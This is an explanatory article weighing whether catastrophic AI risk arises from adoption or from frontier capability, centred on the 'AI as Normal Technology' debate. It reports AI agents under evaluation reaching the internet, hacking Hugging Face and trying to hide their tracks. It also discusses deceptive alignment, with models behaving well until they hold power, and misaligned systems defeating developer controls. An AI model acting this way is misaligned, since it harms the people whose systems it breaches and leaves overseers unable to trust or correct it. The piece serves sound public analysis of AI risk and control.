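# Whether catastrophic AI risk follows adoption or frontier capability

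## What the dispute is about

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a system becomes dangerous on a large scale when people put it to work or as soon as it exists. A hospital that wants an AI model to warn its doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has to test the model on its own patients, satisfy regulators and change ward routines, which can take years. A criminal who wants to use the same model to break into the hospital's computers can start the day he gets it. Lawmakers who expect danger to grow as slowly as the hospital's use of AI will think they have time to watch for problems and correct them. Those who worry more about the criminal will want rules in place before anyone releases the model.

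The best-known statement of the first position, the deployment view, is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They see the benefits and risks of AI as coming primarily from deployment, the use of a system for real tasks, and expect slow-moving institutions to have time to respond. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restated the view five months later without the word "primarily", which makes the claim a good deal stronger. Their critics hold the frontier view, that a sufficiently capable system is dangerous once it exists because of what its holder can do with it or what it may do by itself. A third position, the defence-lag view, locates the risk in the period after attackers obtain a capability and before defences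 against it are ready.

These positions are less opposed than they sound. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Their argument about deliberate attacks depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

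### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm too large for a society to absorb by its ordinary means, such as an engineered epidemic or a long power grid failure. The term has no agreed threshold in deaths or money. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists harms that are large but not catastrophic: heavy job losses in particular occupations, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, and democratic backsliding. They consider these harms more important than catastrophic ones if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, so a person can expect AI to do great damage and still hold the deployment view. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because its capabilities are classified. This is a large omission in an argument about who can do harm with advanced AI, because armed forces are among the most likely to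 try.

In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the system fails at its intended job. A small example is the sepsis warning tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. The model was trained on data that included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it did well in internal tests by relying on a clue that exists only after a doctor suspects the illness. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms.

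Misuse is harm done by a person who uses AI with ill intent. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a fraudulent email to an employee of a large company. The attacker collects personal details from social media, picks targets, writes messages tailored to them and exploits the compromised accounts. Writing a persuasive email is harmless in itself, and the model that writes it has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud.

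Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, with no ill-intentioned person behind it. The system follows its design or instructions, but these failed to capture what people wanted. For example, one agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same area forever, hitting the same targets to collect points, and never finished the race. A catastrophe would involve a far more capable system with this kind of flaw and real power. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question.

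Slow adoption affects the risks from accidents, misuse and misalignment differently. An accident requires someone to rely on the system, so the risk of accidents can hardly grow faster than use. Misuse requires only one person with access. A misaligned system can do harm once it is running and can act on something outside itself, which may already be the case during a developer's tests. Years of caution in hospitals are therefore good evidence about accidents there, but weak evidence about the other risks.

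### Capability, access and use

The word "diffusion" often covers several things at once. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, including the changes it may require in organisations, customs and law. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that adoption "is about software use, not availability". Before anyone can adopt a system, someone must build it and the user must be able to get it. Frontier capability is what the most capable existing systems can do, whether or not their developers have released them. The spread of access is the growth in the number of people and organisations who can obtain a capability, whether or not they use it.

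A capable AI model can exist without the public having access to it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #188* that in autumn 2026 the American developer OpenAI withdrew a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures. The same week, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with test scores and a price, but outsiders could not yet try it.

Access can also widen without any advance in frontier capability. Developers sell smaller models cheaply. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* lists Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $0.50 per million of output, a twentieth of Google's price for Argon. Developers of open-weight models widen access further by publishing the parameters. Anyone with the hardware can then run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First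 Amendment Institute that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most.

Use can also trail far behind access. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, for nearly a year, and hardly anyone used them. People were held back by having to choose the model from a menu. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically after August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with an automatic switch that chose the model for the user.

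Developers complicate this order because they can use a model before anyone else has access to it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, because of AI, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. The figure is self-reported, and code shipped is a loose measure of progress, but it points to heavy use inside the company. Whether such internal use counts as deployment is part of the dispute. If it does, the deployment view can account for harm from a model that no customer has used, but it then gives much less assurance that there will be time to respond. If it does not, harm from a model in testing would be a counterexample to that view.

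### National and international rules

National rules are the laws and regulations a state makes and enforces within its own jurisdiction, such as the supervision of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration. The European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, works in much the same way inside the Union. Binding international rules are obligations that states accept towards each other, normally by treaty and often with inspections. The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Voluntary pledges fall into neither category. An example is the White House accord on AI safety that technology leaders signed in autumn 2026, which was only "morally binding", in the phrase Mowshowitz quotes.

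Whether catastrophic risk comes from adoption or from frontier capability might affect which kind of rule a government should want. Narayanan and Kapoor compare accidents in the use of AI to nuclear power. An unsafe reactor mainly harms the country that runs it, so each government has its own reasons to regulate, and nuclear power had no equivalent of the arms race in nuclear weapons. If catastrophic risk from AI is similar, national laws on the use of AI can address most of it. If instead a model is dangerous once a single laboratory has trained it, even a country that uses AI carefully and under strict rules is exposed to whatever a laboratory abroad builds. Its own law may not reach that laboratory, which is the basic argument for a treaty.

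The inference is loose, though. A computer worm crosses borders whether or not its author used frontier AI, so someone who holds the deployment view may still want international rules. A treaty may also be needed but unworkable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, for which they see no counterpart in AI. They would rather governments invested in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

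### The exchange since 2025

"AI as Normal Technology" appeared in the same month as "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The two were debated so much that Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* opens with them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It said the main disagreement was that it expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September 2025 guide that Alexander's response had mostly talked past them, because the limits they had in mind lie outside AI systems and better technical design cannot remove them. In November 2025 members of both camps published a joint statement in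 Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the most urgent disputes over AI policy are fundamentally about whether AI is normal. He accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy but rejected their account of the risks. They answered him the same month in their essay on extraordinary government intervention. In July Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement.

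The joint statement narrowed the dispute considerably. Its signatories define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. They disagree about whether such a system can be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it would have to learn through a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median date for strong AGI, Lifland gave 2035 and Larsen gave 2033.

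Thompson's halfway position is consistent by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account. They write that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that a reader may accept one set without the other. Much of the public argument has since moved on to self-improvement. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Smith complained that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across was about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow frontier development to prevent it.

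### Frontier capability in late 2026

The newest leading models in November 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini Neon. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* puts Astra level with Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and three points behind it on the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis's index. The most striking results are in mathematics. By Mowshowitz's count, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October, using an average of three hours of computing per question. His *AI #196* then reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of machine-checkable code to 76,000.

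A computer can check such a proof line by line, but little professional work can be checked this way. Narayanan and Kapoor have long warned that the tasks easiest to score are the least like the work that matters in practice. Many forecasters nevertheless revised their dates after a November report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Earlier in the year, Anthropic said "We are not there yet" about fully autonomous self-improvement.

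## The case that risk arises when AI is put to use

Fast progress at the frontier is not by itself evidence against the deployment view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that they expect society to change slowly even if AI capabilities keep advancing quickly. They think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis that AI is a "normal technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed a great deal over several decades. They use the phrase to describe AI today, to forecast its future, and to advise people to treat it as a tool that they can and should keep under control. They say this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

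Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI's benefits and risks both arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They conclude that how fast AI methods improve has no direct bearing on AI's effects. Many steps lie between a new capability and its effects on society, and people can intervene at each one.

### From invention to diffusion

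The chain begins with invention, the development of new methods such as large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict and write language. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption and diffusion follow, as people start to use the products and as organisations change how they work to accommodate them. In his slides for the World Bank, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a measure and its own speed limits.

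| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | The last steps from model to product; unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

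Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the limits to invention. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more. But they say their argument would hold even if AI sped up research on AI methods without limit.

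Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow innovation is the self-driving car. Better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the drives produce better data, and the data improve the software. This process took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved through a similar loop by playing chess against itself. It started with little more than the rules and surpassed every human within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress to that of self-driving cars wherever mistakes have serious consequences and the task is hard to simulate well. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every industry, or even in every firm.

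The AI Futures Project objected that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argued that self-driving cars took two decades because the software needed so much data, and that a system that learned from fewer examples would need less time. This is a good reply about cars, but it is weaker for drug trials and economic policy, two of Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples, because part of the delay there comes from waiting to see how patients or an economy respond.

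Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in the most consequential uses. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 applications that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models. One reason is that complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's sepsis tool, which had a flaw that internal tests missed and that was found after hospitals began using it.

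But the sepsis tool is also evidence against their view. The medical study they cite for its failure describes the tool as "widely implemented". Hospitals are among the most cautious institutions, yet they were using a faulty system on patients before outside researchers exposed the fault.

Narayanan and Kapoor use factory electrification as their example of slow diffusion. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them, and finding out what worked took experiments across many industries. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add the example of air traffic control, which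 still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of failing to modernise it are plain.

### Separate arguments about the economy and safety

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more capable AI will not remove the barriers to diffusion, just as better electric motors would not have removed the need to rearrange factories. They add that automating a task tends to make its product cheaper and less valuable, so people move on to work that machines cannot yet do. They therefore consider it implausible that AI could automate a vast part of the economy at one moment.

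The safety argument rests mainly on control, which means restricting an AI system from outside, for example by monitoring it or limiting its access to other computers. Alignment, by contrast, changes the system itself, usually through training, so that it is less likely to do harm. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that control without alignment is possible, does not seem "particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough. The economic and safety arguments share a few premises, chiefly that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

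The original essay does not number its premises, but the safety argument comes to roughly this:

1. The danger lies in an AI system's power, its ability to change its environment. A system can be highly capable and have little power.
2. AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They may bring AI systems more and more power, and that power may lead to a loss of human control.
3. People can break this chain at its first step, by preventing capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe.
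4. This is feasible because AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with the help of AI.
5. Developers and users have many ways to control a system without relying on its being aligned.
6. Organisations will not trust a system with major decisions until it has proved reliable in minor ones.
7. Defences downstream of the model, such as secure software and email filters, protect against both malicious users and misaligned systems.

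If all this is true, people can prevent a catastrophe without first solving alignment.

People who fear superintelligence would intervene at the second step of the chain. They doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that a powerful system will not turn against human interests. The AI Futures Project also values control, but as a way to buy time while AI is still close to human level. It compares the later problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has to worry about spies among its own employees even if its computer security is excellent.

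Whether control can work indefinitely depends largely on the fourth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the computer, but they think few real tasks are like chess. They argue that in many other tasks, human performance is already near the limit and the remaining errors come from chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

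The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. Forecasting has improved within living memory, from television pundits to the "superforecasters" identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and then to statistical methods that combine many people's predictions. At any earlier point, an observer could have mistaken the best performance so far for the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability was never fixed by biology and that better AI tools improve human performance too. This reply works only as long as the human contributes something. If a forecaster can do no better than accept the machine's answer, as in chess, the fourth premise fails for forecasting.

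### How far control and early tests can go

The fifth premise is better supported. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay rejects requiring human approval of every AI action, since the human tends to start approving actions without scrutiny or the firm loses out to a less careful rival. Many familiar techniques fall between that and leaving all safety decisions to the AI. Auditors can check a system before and during use. Monitoring can alert a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour, and a circuit breaker can halt it automatically. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible, or have simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

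Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to use these techniques mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Their evidence again comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, reputed to have a strong safety culture, leads on safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also describe social media companies as an exception, since these companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms and neither customers nor regulators stopped them in time. Social harms are harder to trace to an algorithm than car crashes are to a manufacturer, so the incentive to control AI will be weakest where the harm is hardest to attribute.

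The sixth premise is the most distinctive and the most open to objection. Narayanan and Kapoor introduce it in answer to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They describe a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would give it control of anything important.

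The AI Futures Project answered with the example of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Grok had instructions to avoid political correctness, and after an update in 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of violent abuse. The company withdrew it briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it for factual questions. The fault did appear in a fairly minor role, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But their argument also depends on companies withholding trust after such faults, and Grok's users and owners hardly withheld any.

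Early tests are also less informative if a system can behave well only until it has power, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They consider it an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and use AI to detect deception. This argument rests on the hope that detection research will advance quickly enough, which makes it weaker than the claim that bad systems fail their early tests.

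In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. These admissions bear directly on the sixth premise, because extending trust gradually offers no protection if a system can do harm during the tests meant to establish whether to trust it.

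They still prefer control to alignment. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that further money would do more good spent on control. They also see support for their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to do serious harm. But they now call control "not a solved problem", though it had not seemed particularly hard in 2025, and they are only "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace with capabilities, given the right investment and policy.

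### What the argument says about attackers

An attacker intends to do harm, so he doesn't care whether a hospital or a bank would trust the system. Narayanan and Kapoor grant in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance and on how well society prepares.

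The 2025 essay already contained most of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that training models to refuse could be the main defence, because a model cannot tell a fraudster's email from a marketer's. They favoured defences at the points where attacks arrive. Email filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious websites, and operating systems can deny access to intruders. For biological weapons, suppliers can screen orders for materials. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that AI helps defenders, who can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them.

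The 2026 essay adds a precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and the tools became a standard part of cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such transitions can be painful. When computer viruses and worms were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and attackers had the advantage for a while. They think AI might give attackers the advantage again, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

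Slow adoption by hospitals, banks and government offices gives no protection against an attacker who already has a capable model, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that it does. A common summary of their position, that slow adoption will hold back catastrophe, is therefore wrong about misuse. *ai is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, gives a version of this summary when it describes their "central logic" as a leap from the gradual arrival of impacts to continuity with past technologies.

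However, they have done much to encourage the misreading. The 2025 guide argues that because risks appear on deployment, people need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development". In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the writer Yascha Mounk that many bottlenecks stand between rising capability and its impacts, "both good and bad", just after he had listed threats to humanity's existence among the predicted impacts. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, predicted that the slogan "AI as Normal Technology" would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

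Part of the confusion comes from the word "deployment". When a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the risk does arise on deployment, but that doesn't mean the harm will be delayed. The guide warns that "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" for the release of a capability in a product, which can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a further reason to conclude that there will be time to respond. They can rely on slow adoption for accidents, but for misuse they have to rely on the strength of the defences.

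Adoption matters more for misalignment than their separation of the two arguments suggests. The sixth premise is that organisations start by giving a system small tasks and trust it with more as it proves reliable. The common summary is therefore partly right here. Anyone who expects firms to adopt AI hastily has reason to doubt the safety argument as well as the economic one.

### Misalignment as a "speculative" risk

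Narayanan and Kapoor's second response to worries about catastrophic misalignment is to question what kind of risk it is. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty came from imprecise measurements of a course that was already set, and further observations resolved it. When an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty comes mostly from the unpredictability of future events, and more observation now would remove little of it.

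Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when research could show whether the true risk is zero. The asteroid was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. They classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative because the paperclip scenario depends on assumptions about AI systems that may turn out to be false. They also reject attempts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but there are no past cases of AI catastrophe and no precise model of it.

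The AI Futures Project objected first that the distinction is incoherent. Nuclear war has no agreed probability either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. In one public exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0% or 100%. In both cases, the outcome could also depend on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, or whether future AI systems will behave like agents with goals. The AI Futures Project concluded that the difference is one of degree.

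This objection succeeds against the use of probabilities but not against the distinction itself. Nuclear weapons exist and work, and the uncertainty is about whether anyone will use them. With misalignment, people disagree about whether the mechanism for a catastrophe exists at all. This difference is real and makes research more valuable. But if numbers without a firm basis are unfit for policy, so are the estimates for nuclear war and for several harms that Narayanan and Kapoor consider more important. As the AI Futures Project pointed out, nobody has a precise model of how AI will erode social trust.

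The distinction also does not measure how large a risk is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment have a 20% chance of being true, and that if they are true, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so a government that has to act today faces the same odds as in the nuclear example. The only advantage of the speculative risk is that research might move the 10% to zero or to 50%, and this helps only if the answer comes before the harm. Astronomers had seven years to watch YR4, but there is no guarantee of that much time for AI.

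The second objection was that the distinction, even if coherent, leads to bad decisions. The AI Futures Project recalled a column from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and expected a pandemic, while the other thought this required too many unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof was a disaster, and the AI Futures Project thought it was the same mistake to treat deep uncertainty as evidence of safety. It acknowledged that some scares come to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asked only that governments act on their best judgement.

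COVID-19 is an imperfect parallel to catastrophic AI risk because by March 2020 the virus was already spreading, and earlier pandemics had shown what such a virus could do. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers and build resilience, all of which would help if catastrophic misalignment proved real.

The objection is stronger against another of their recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to cautiously pursue, for now, some policies, including support for open model releases, that they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They want governments to stay ready to change course, but by the time research showed that the risk was not zero, it would be too late to do so for open-weight models already published.

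## The case that risk arises with frontier capability itself

Slow adoption does not reassure people who hold the frontier view, because some of its leading advocates expect slow adoption too. They think the decisive events could happen inside a few AI companies while hospitals, law firms and government offices carry on much as before. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said he expects companies to automate their own AI research first. He expects faster research to then bring the abilities that today's systems lack, such as learning a job from as few examples as a person needs, and eventually AI that surpasses the best humans at everything. Kokotajlo expects most people to be doing their jobs in much the same way when this happens, so evidence of slow adoption does not count against his forecast.

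The forecast does not depend on a sudden jump either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous but points out that continuous progress can still be very fast. In the joint statement in Asterisk, Kokotajlo and his co-authors likewise described progress as continuous but accelerating rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research. The two camps disagree about whether people will have time to react.

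The argument depends heavily on the prediction that self-improvement will start within two to ten years. The AI Futures Project assumes this in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor and refers readers to its separate forecasts for the reasons. For people who think superintelligence is impossible, it argues that humanity would still have to deal with AI systems as capable as the brightest people, working many times faster and available in any number of copies. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI that is no more capable than people who work with its help, so even this weaker assumption goes beyond theirs.

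Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most extreme position. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, regardless of who built it or whether anyone else had adopted it.

### Three routes to catastrophe without wide adoption

A dangerous capability could cause a catastrophe through a single malicious user, a misaligned system, or a small group with a capability nobody else has. Each route depends on different assumptions, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

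A malicious user does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI, but does need access to a model. Kokotajlo points out that such a user may get the model before its developer releases it. He told 80,000 Hours that security experts inside and outside the AI companies think it would be very hard to stop the Chinese government from stealing a model if it tried. Companies could keep research teams apart and restrict who handles a model's parameters, but he says they mostly choose not to because it would slow them down against their rivals. Kokotajlo did not name the experts, so this is weak evidence about any particular company. But both sides accept that theft is possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the shocks that governments should prepare for.

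Access leads to catastrophe only if the model helps the attacker do something he could not otherwise do, and if defences fail. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about biological weapons is already widely available online. Restricting dangerous materials and equipment would work against terrorists with or without AI. The comparison with the internet is fair for a model that repeats published facts, but less convincing for one that can work out why an experiment failed and suggest what to try next, because a would-be terrorist cannot get that help from a web page.

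A misaligned system can do harm without a malicious user and without being released. It needs goals that conflict with its developer's, a way to act on the outside world, and enough ability to defeat the developer's controls. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face found a way to act on the outside world during a test. The AI Futures Project is more concerned about this risk than about attackers with open-weight models. It expects the models that companies keep to themselves to become dangerous long before open ones do.

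A small group, such as the leadership of an AI company or part of a government, could also take power using a capability no one else has. The group would need AI that obeys it, so this danger can exist even if researchers solve alignment.

### The argument from the fastest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption came largely from cautious institutions. The AI Futures Project replied that the two had looked at the most conservative actors, but the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a tool to predict sepsis had to hold long meetings, sign a contract worth millions, connect the tool to its computers and train its doctors. But a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion of a treatment plan only has to type in the plan. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal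 professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed the institutions that were expected to slow adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that one can learn little from such figures without knowing what people use the AI for. Most doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% probably has more to do with whom the surveys asked, and how, than with any change in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a second opinion is a sensible use of an unreliable tool, since the doctor still makes the decision.

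The AI Futures Project says that most of its case concerns adoption by AI companies, governments and militaries, so adoption by doctors and lawyers is a side issue. If a single AI company can cause a catastrophe, the danger depends on the least careful company, and even widespread caution among hospitals does not reduce it.

The argument is strongest for AI companies. They face little regulation, know better than anyone how to use AI, and can start using a new model as soon as they have trained it. They also say they want to automate their research. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI is that it can be used to speed up AI research. This supports the claim that these companies will adopt AI quickly, but it does not establish that their research will then speed up enough to produce superintelligence. The AI Futures Project argues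 for that step elsewhere.

The evidence shows that governments use AI often but give it little power. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that in April 2025 several news outlets reported that AI might have produced the Trump administration's tariff rates, because four popular models suggested the same odd formula when asked. The administration denied it but would not say who had done the calculation. If the reports were right, an official used AI for a very consequential decision without any of the testing that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But a bad tariff is an ordinary policy mistake, which a government can reverse. The AI Futures Project is more worried about a feedback loop in which AI influences the regulation of AI, but it gives no example of this.

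Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if adoption were very fast, regulators might be unable to intervene before it was too late. As of April 2025, they knew of no case of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where there were no regulatory barriers, and they called the adoption rate of new applications a key metric to track. But an average rate could be misleading if the danger lies with a few companies whose internal use outsiders cannot see.

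### The dispute over military AI

Militaries are the hardest of the three groups to assess, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave them out. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they agree that military AI is an area of concern but exclude it because it "involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". This is a reasonable limit for one essay, since outsiders can hardly measure how fast an army adopts a secret system.

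The AI Futures Project appreciated that Narayanan and Kapoor were open about excluding the military, but argued that no one can dismiss the possibility of an arms race without considering it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each country to avoid unsafe AI out of self-interest, but a government that fears losing a war may accept some accidents at home. The AI Futures Project also expects that opponents of regulation who say their country has to compete with China would, if pressed, say they largely mean military competition.

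Excluding the military also affects the analysis of civilian policy. The US armed forces depend on companies such as OpenAI and Google, which make the country's most advanced AI. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year earlier than the scenario "AI 2027" had predicted. The AI Futures Project concludes that a government will hesitate to restrict civilian developers if its military needs their models. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot exclude the military and still assume that governments will be free to regulate AI companies as they regulate carmakers or airlines.

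Kokotajlo expects the pressure to grow. He told 80,000 Hours that governments will come to see a rival's self-improving AI as a threat to their existence, much as a country without nuclear weapons sees a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme. He thinks the threat may be worse, because there are strong norms against using nuclear weapons and none against using superintelligence on a rival. His prediction depends on governments believing that superintelligence is near.

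Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They observe that talk of a race between the United States and China has focused on building models, and that they had seen no similar rush to adopt AI haphazardly. This is good news if the danger lies in adoption, but if a model can be dangerous in the laboratory, the race to build models is itself the problem. Militaries may also adopt AI slowly, since they are large bureaucracies and have no use for weapons they can't control. The Defense Department's contracts show only that it intends to use AI, and neither camp has good evidence about how fast it will do so.

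### The espionage argument against control

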